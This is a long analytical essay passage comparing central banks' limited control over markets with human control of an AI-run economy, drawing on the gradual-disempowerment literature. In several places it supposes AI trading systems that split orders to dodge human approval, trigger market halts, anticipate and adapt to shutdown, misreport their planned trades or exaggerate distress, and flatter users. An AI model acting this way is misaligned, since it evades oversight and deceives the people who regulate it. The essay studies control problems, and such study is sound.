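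European officials had sounded more anxious two months earlier, at the European Central Bank's conference in Sintra, Portugal. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reports that many speakers there feared they had few tools, if any, to stop AI from disrupting finance. Tobias Adrian of the IMF asked how supervisors should assess a loan that an AI agent had approved for reasons it could not explain.

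In *Agents of change*, a more measured speech at the same conference, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Since June, the Bank has been working with Germany's Bundesbank on the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market so that officials can watch how they behave.

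### Human approval and off switches

The simplest remedy is to require a person to approve large trades. Suppose a firm's AI places 10,000 orders a day and 1 percent of them are large enough to need approval. An employee who spends five minutes on each of those 100 orders needs more than eight hours. If regulators lower the threshold to cover 10 percent of orders, the same employee has 30 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. The AI can also avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones.

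Brunnermeier raises the deeper problem that if nobody can explain a trade, the person approving it knows no more than anyone else. Approval then gives the courts someone to blame but doesn't give that person effective control. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person check everything an agent does. Approval probably works best for rare, slow decisions, such as whether a bank should enter a new market, where somebody has a week to ask questions.

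Trading halts also give people time, but traders can anticipate them. If trading stops when an index has fallen 7 percent, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to hurry once it is down 6 percent, and that rush to sell can cause the halt. AI traders might also trigger a halt on purpose to freeze out rivals. Regulators could make the threshold slightly random, but they would then sometimes stop a market that was about to recover.

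A shut-off power would go further by letting the authorities disconnect AI traders altogether. Suppose a bank's system has bought £1 billion of bonds from a client and is selling futures to protect the bank against a fall in price. If the authorities switch the system off after it has sold £400 million of futures, the bank has no protection on the other £600 million, and a 5 percent fall costs it £30 million. Many firms would lose protection in this way at the same moment that the automated buyers disappeared.

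*AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) adds that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it. Brunnermeier calls the kill switch partly an illusion. Officials would formally control it, but they would not dare use it if doing so would cause more damage than the crash. Breeden still wants to study market-wide switches for cases in which faulty models cause a meltdown. Such switches would be easier to use against one faulty system than against all of them.

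### Separate markets for human traders

The power to shut down a market is more credible if trading can continue elsewhere. Brunnermeier therefore proposes separate venues, one for fast AI trading and one for slow, simple orders. If the fast market malfunctioned, regulators could close it and let essential trades move to the slow one. The slow market would also keep human traders in practice, much as some central banks stay able to distribute cash in case electronic payments fail.

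Splitting a market into fast and slow parts makes it harder to find a buyer or seller in either, so everyone pays a little more to trade on ordinary days. Regulators would also struggle to enforce the split, because a person in the slow market can type in whatever an AI system recommends. Price falls would still spread from one market to the other. If bonds fell 5 percent in the fast market within a minute, owners would rush to sell in the slow one at the old price.

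A milder version leaves everyone in one market but slows it down. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a minute and fills them all at a single price, so being a thousandth of a second faster no longer helps. Brunnermeier suggests such auctions, with randomised timing, mainly to make silent collusion harder, since traders could not quickly spot and punish a rival who stopped colluding. The auctions would also give people time to notice a crash, though not the ability to understand its cause.

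### Blunt rules and random ones

Detailed rules give a clever opponent more loopholes to exploit. Suppose a bank must hold capital, meaning its owners' money, worth 2 percent of assets that regulators class as safe and 8 percent of riskier ones. With £8 million of capital, it can own £400 million of safe assets or £100 million of riskier ones. An AI system can search thousands of securities for those that count as safe but pay like risky ones. Under a flat requirement of 5 percent, the bank can own £160 million of either, and finding a mislabelled security doesn't let it own more.

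The flat rule has obvious drawbacks. A bank that really holds safe assets has to shrink from £400 million to £160 million, while one that openly holds risky assets can grow. Brunnermeier admits that blunt rules are a retreat. He also thinks regulators must enforce them strictly, because banks will try to exploit any exception. People would then control a rule they can understand and check, but they could not make sensible exceptions.

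Knowing a central bank's rescue rule helps traders position themselves to be rescued, whereas knowing a borrowing limit doesn't weaken it. Central banks have traditionally stayed vague about whom they would save, but Brunnermeier expects AI to infer the rule from their past behaviour. He thinks only real randomness, within announced bounds, would keep traders uncertain.

Suppose a fund makes £10 million from a risky bet if the central bank rescues it in a crisis, and loses £30 million otherwise. The bet pays off on average only if the chance of rescue is above 75 percent. A central bank that rescued funds seven times in ten, at random, would therefore make the bet unattractive. But three times in ten it would have to allow a collapse it could have stopped, because of a random draw. Few officials would go through with that, and traders know it. Randomising smaller things, such as the time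 or size of a bond purchase, is much more believable but deters less.

By the same reasoning, Brunnermeier sees a case for central banks to say less. Warsh has already moved in that direction for his own reasons. He repeated in his Jackson Hole speech that he did not want to offer guidance on future decisions, Fortune (2026) reported. But a central bank that says little about future rates gives up some of its influence over long-term yields. AI systems might also still work out its plans from cues such as the chair's facial expressions, leaving only human traders uncertain. Brunnermeier also considers separate press conferences for people and machines, but expects them to help only partly.

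### Going around the market

If traders exploit every signal a central bank sends, the bank could stop relying on signals. It could set long-term yields by buying and selling bonds, steer loans to particular borrowers, or pay interest to the public on a digital currency. Central banks in poorer countries with small bond markets already use more direct methods, such as limits on bank lending.

Officials would have more say over their lending but would know less about who should get loans. They would also make choices that Tucker thinks belong to elected politicians. Australia's yield target shows that directly controlling one price gives traders a reason to test that control. Brunnermeier sees some value in direct powers that the central bank rarely uses, because traders have less to gain from holding a market hostage if the central bank can operate without that market.

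### Talking to the machines

Danielsson and Uthemann would rather the authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to private ones. A central bank's system could query each large fund's system for its planned response to a rise in yields of one percentage point, then add up the results. In September 2022 the Bank of England had to rely on an estimate of forced sales supplied by fund managers who wanted help. A direct link could produce a broader estimate in minutes.

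The answers would not be binding, so a system might trade differently from how it said it would. It might also exaggerate its distress to get a rescue. The questions would reveal what was worrying the central bank, unless it asked about hundreds of scenarios every day. Officials could partly check the answers against what each system later did in smaller shocks. If people still had time to read the results, they would be better informed.

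Brunnermeier would go further and require supervisors to have a more capable model than any released to the public. That would directly reduce the gap in understanding, but companies would have to hand over their best systems early, and officials might not understand their own AI any better than they understand the traders'. He also suggests a stress test in which a widely used model suddenly fails or its maker withdraws it, to see whether banks could switch to another. This is one of his less demanding proposals, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the scenario.

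Regulators could also try to shape AI traders' goals. Brunnermeier proposes systems that treat their instructions as incomplete and infer what the authorities intend by observing their behavior. A system that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Breeden asks whether agents' goals could include public ones, such as financial stability. But a fund whose AI holds back for the public good will earn less than a rival whose AI doesn't, so any such requirement would have to cover everyone. Supervisors would also need to verify those goals, which Brunnermeier's scenario assumes they can't do. Rajan is more hopeful that researchers will make models easier to interpret.

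### Responding at machine speed

An automatic response is the only one of these remedies that lets the central bank act as fast as the traders. Danielsson and Uthemann propose facilities that start lending or buying as soon as the market meets a preset condition. Central banks already run simple standing facilities, such as the Fed's offer to take cash overnight, and traders gain nothing by understanding that offer perfectly.

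A crisis facility is harder to design because traders may want to trigger it. Suppose a bond has fallen from 100 to 92, and the central bank has promised to buy at 95 if the price reaches 90. A fund with £10 billion of these bonds could sell £1 billion to push the price down to 90, then sell the rest to the central bank at 95. Compared with selling everything at 92, it would lose at most £20 million on the first sales and gain £270 million on the rest. If the central bank offered only 88, nobody would profit from triggering the purchases, but a fund that goes bankrupt at 89 would fail before the help arrived.

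Choosing the condition is difficult too. A facility that acted whenever the ten-year yield moved by 0.15 percentage points within ten minutes would have intervened in the Treasury market on 15 October 2014, when the market recovered without help. It might have missed the much more serious sell-off of March 2020, which was spread over nine days.

The Bank of England changed the terms of its 2022 rescue as it went along, mostly for good reasons. An automatic facility would have needed instructions for every change before anyone knew what sort of crisis it would face. People would still make those decisions, but while writing the rule, perhaps years earlier and with the previous crisis in mind.

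A compromise would be to let the facility run alone for a few hours, up to a fixed amount, and then require a committee's approval to continue. The cap would limit the cost of a badly written rule. But by the time the committee met, traders would have borrowed and bought assuming the support would continue, and ending it could cause the crash it had just prevented.

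## How far the comparison with human control of an AI-run economy holds

The troubles of central banks suggest a pessimistic argument about human control of an AI-run economy:

1. Central banks have legal control of a point through which much economic activity must pass.
2. Markets have overpowered them anyway.
3. An economy run by AI systems would be larger, faster and harder to understand than those markets.
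4. So people who kept legal control of only a few decisive points in it would have little effective control.

The argument uses the historical record of central banks to support a forecast about an AI-run economy. Its conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that human powers over AI would fail for the same reasons as the powers of central banks.

### What the record supports

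Central banks control the settlement balances that commercial banks use to pay one another. The Bank of England kept this power over British banks in 1992, when it lost control of the pound's price in marks. Sterling's fall would be a good guide to human control of AI only if people's powers over AI resembled foreign reserves, which shrink as the authorities use them. The power to license a data centre doesn't shrink with use. Zimbabwe is a better example for pessimists, because people there abandoned the central bank's money, though only after the government had caused hyperinflation.

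Markets have overpowered central banks by making targets too costly to keep. But several central banks defended their targets successfully, so the record does not show that markets usually win.

The three parts of the forecast about an AI-run economy differ greatly in how well they are supported. The argument about size is the weakest, because France kept its peg in the same market that broke sterling's. The argument about speed has better support, because Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew their money faster than anyone could arrange a loan. The idea that AI traders will understand officials better than officials understand them is still hypothetical, and officials will have AI too.

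### A few hundred officials and a whole economy

The same history also supports a more hopeful argument. If a few hundred central bankers and their staff can steer an economy they don't operate, people might steer an AI-run economy through a few decisive powers. Twelve people vote on the policy rate of the $32 trillion US economy. They don't approve its loans, run its firms or understand most of what happens inside them. Yet when they raised the rate by more than five percentage points in 2022 and 2023, market interest rates followed.

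Britain's experience suggests that giving up a decision can improve control. In 1997 ministers handed the policy rate to a committee at the Bank of England but kept the right to set its inflation target, and for years inflation stayed close to it. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues similarly in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that share their aims could increase their effective control.

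But central banks' control is imprecise. American inflation, for example, has been above target for nearly six years. Their control also depends on knowing how people respond. When mortgages get more expensive, households spend less, and central banks have decades of data on how much less. Ministers could check the Bank's work against a published inflation figure every month, and they could have changed the law if they disliked the result. An AI-run economy might have no such figure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* compares this to holding a remote control for the universe without knowing what the buttons do.

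### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, raises a deeper doubt about the hopeful argument. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers, so all of them have to keep large numbers of people alive and reasonably cooperative.

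If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply than people, the dependence on people ends. Managers and ministers who insist on keeping people involved fall behind rivals who don't. Firms that have replaced their workers can then spend some of the profits lobbying for rules that make further replacement easier, and all of this can happen even if no AI system wants power.

In this scenario, politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would draft them, advise politicians on which to pass and explain what existing law meant. People would "nominally maintain sovereignty". To prevent this, the paper considers requiring human oversight of important decisions and, in finance, limiting which assets AI systems may own and which markets they may enter.

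The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with the argument, doubts these remedies would last. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects countries that adopt them to fall behind those that don't. An AI system barred from owning shares could pay a person to hold them. Human overseers would know that they understood less than the system and might lose their jobs if they slowed it down.

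Mowshowitz also answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks when humans were ever in control and expects checks and balances to last. Cowen thinks Chinese and American AI systems are unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz replies that they don't need to, and models of currency attacks support him. In Krugman's model, each trader sells for his own profit, and the peg falls without any agreement. Mowshowitz concedes to Cowen that nobody was ever in overall charge, but claims that institutions which failed people badly enough used to break down because they needed people to function.

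The argument's weak point is its evidence. The paper acknowledges that people find it hard to recognise the effect of governments' dependence on citizens' work because "we have never seen its absence". Governments plausibly treat citizens better when they need their work, but it is conjecture what governments would do if they stopped needing it.

### Would the people at the top keep their power?

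Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax more than half of it. Presidents and company heads would still hold their positions, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where their decisions were leading. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, so he thinks they could agree to stop before they lost power themselves. He also expects the process to be slow enough for people to correct problems as they appear. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

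Kulveit questioned whether legal power would remain real power. In a reply on the online forum LessWrong, he pointed to Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say over it. Another reader objected that kings had not lost their power gradually and peacefully, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. That objection is fair, and it suggests that people at the top would notice and fight. But the royal veto did fade fairly quietly. The monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708.

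Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* responds to the point about advisers by arguing that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers still have human brains. In future, a cheap personal model might face the most expensive system the company could buy. The company's systems could also share one strategy, while millions of personal ones would each pursue something different. Kulveit would still like people to have such representatives, but thinks people also need a state designed to strengthen its citizens. How AI systems of unequal ability would bargain is an open question, and his group cut its experiments on this to almost nothing for lack of money.

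The argument about competition depends on whether keeping humans in charge is a lasting disadvantage. One of the paper's authors imagined two teams of humans and AI, one seeking as much power as possible and the other doing the same but insisting that its humans stay in charge. He expected the first to win. A critic replied that keeping humans in charge might set the second team back only once, after which it would keep pace.

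Suppose the two groups start out equal and the unrestricted one grows by 30 percent a year.

| What human control costs | Share of the group with humans in charge after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its output, once | 47 percent | 47 percent |
| Five points of growth every year | 31 percent | 12 percent |

A one-off disadvantage hardly matters to a group that is more careful than its competitors, but a permanent one eventually leaves it with little. Requiring a person to approve each decision looks like a permanent disadvantage, because AI systems will probably keep getting faster and people won't. Ownership may be different. Davidson notes that he could let his AI make as much money as possible without ever checking in, and still own the proceeds. So competition threatens human approval more than human ownership, at least while courts enforce property rights and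 the AI actually works for its owner.

Davidson also set out the best case he could against his own view. In this scenario, AI systems flatter customers because that sells, and companies stop offering truthful systems because the truth makes the companies look bad. Leaders then lack the honest advisers his optimism depends on. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the scenario unlikely, partly because companies' own staff would want accurate answers.

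### Can people correct the problem in time?

Central banks have often corrected their mistakes, though usually after losing to the market. Britain replaced its monetary policy within weeks of leaving the Exchange Rate Mechanism, and Australia's central bank dropped its yield target after the market forced it to. In both cases people recovered from a failure, which is possible only if the failure leaves them able to act.

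*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Britain came nowhere near this in 1992, when it lost one target but kept its government, courts and currency, and even Zimbabwe's government stayed in power.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios overlook resistance. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse and leave out strikes, protests and political conflict. He expects the mere prospect of very capable AI to provoke such conflict, which could slow, reverse or redirect AI's spread. The way the Fed won independence from the Treasury in 1951 fits his account, since it depended on a public quarrel and on allies in Congress.

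This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička's historical examples come from societies that needed human workers and soldiers. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore probably be most effective early, when many people would still consider it premature.

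### Forbidding something is easier than fixing its price

In most of the defeats in this history, a central bank failed to hold a price. A central bank that fixes a price has to buy from everyone who wants to sell at it, so each new seller makes the price harder to hold. A government that forbids a sale has to find and punish the people who disobey, as Malaysia did with its currency controls in 1998, but it doesn't have to buy anything or know the right price. So a failed peg is poor evidence about what would happen if a government ordered companies to switch off an AI system.

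The traders of 1992 were also people and firms subject to the law. They beat the Bank of England with trades that Britain had chosen to legalise in 1979, and Parliament could have banned those trades again. AI systems can't go to prison, but the companies that run them have offices, bank accounts and data centres that the law can reach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would extend that reach by giving AI agents a legal identity through a special kind of company with a human owner. Its reply to fears of disempowerment is that people will still vote and regulate AI. But Kulveit and his co-authors fear disempowerment even though they expect people to keep those formal powers, so this doesn't answer their concern.

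Human control is not guaranteed even if AI-run firms obey the law. The traders who broke sterling's peg acted legally, and AI-run firms could likewise make a policy unaffordable through legal decisions about where to invest.

A veto can also fail because its holder doesn't dare to use it. The Bank of England didn't dare to refuse a rescue in September 2022. Similarly, a government could become too afraid to shut down AI systems as people lost the ability to take over the systems' work.

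Suppose the United States had to halt most of its AI systems for a week. A week's output is worth about $600 billion. The halt would cost about $120 billion if people could still produce 80 percent of that output without those systems, and $540 billion if they could produce only 10 percent. Under the same law, a government facing $300 billion of expected harm from a faulty system would order the halt in the first case and hesitate in the second.

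*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 draft, assumes that engineers know how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, but still finds eight ways for people to lose control permanently. In one, shutting the systems down becomes too disruptive because everything depends on them. In another, organisations that ever use their veto lose out to those that never do, so the veto remains a formal power that goes unused. People might also give up control willingly because they have grown attached to an AI system or believe it deserves rights.

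If every organisation halted its systems together, none would lose ground, but each would do best if its rivals halted while it carried on. The draft suggests that governments and companies may face this choice only once, with no later chance to punish those that break an agreement to halt. Davidson thinks they would face it repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Central banks offer little evidence either way, because a country that raises its policy rate doesn't usually need its rivals to do the same.

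A veto is also limited to preventing things. A government could stop an AI system from buying farmland, but that wouldn't make the system grow food that people could afford. For that, officials would need to use taxes, subsidies or prices, and would again have to predict how AI systems would respond. The defeats of central banks are much more relevant to this kind of control than to vetoes.

### If AI-run firms paid for the state

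The US federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If AI systems replaced most workers, much of that money would have to come from the firms that ran the systems.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 10 of them from AI-run firms. Halting half of those firms for three months would cost it 1.25 units. If the firms paid 80 units, the same order would cost 10. A regulator might then put off acting because the government couldn't comfortably lose the tax, much as a central bank can delay under fiscal dominance. As with the central bank, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulator delayed because it feared for the budget or because it honestly judged the systems safe.

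The comparison is inexact. A government with its own currency could borrow or create money to get through a three-month halt, although the money would buy less if the halt also stopped production. AI-run firms would also depend on the state for its courts and electricity grid. No government has yet relied mainly on taxes from AI-run firms, so the whole scenario is conjecture.

The closest real cases are states that depend on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments such as those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has also earned a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it was already one when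 it found the oil.

Oil states are better evidence for Davidson's fear than for Kulveit's. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, and by 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out the American owners of its main oil company. Oil money made the rulers of these countries less dependent on the public, but it didn't put their governments under the oil companies' control. AI-run firms might be harder for governments to control, because they could move some of their work abroad, while an oil field can't be moved.

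The same paper recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose interest in their citizens. That would raise money for people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make the state more reliant on AI. Davidson suggests giving everyone some of the proceeds to invest and letting them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on each year's budget, though they would still need the state to protect their property. They would also lose money whenever the government halted the firms they owned, and might vote against it. Similarly, British ministers hesitated to raise interest rates in September 1992 because millions of voters had mortgages.
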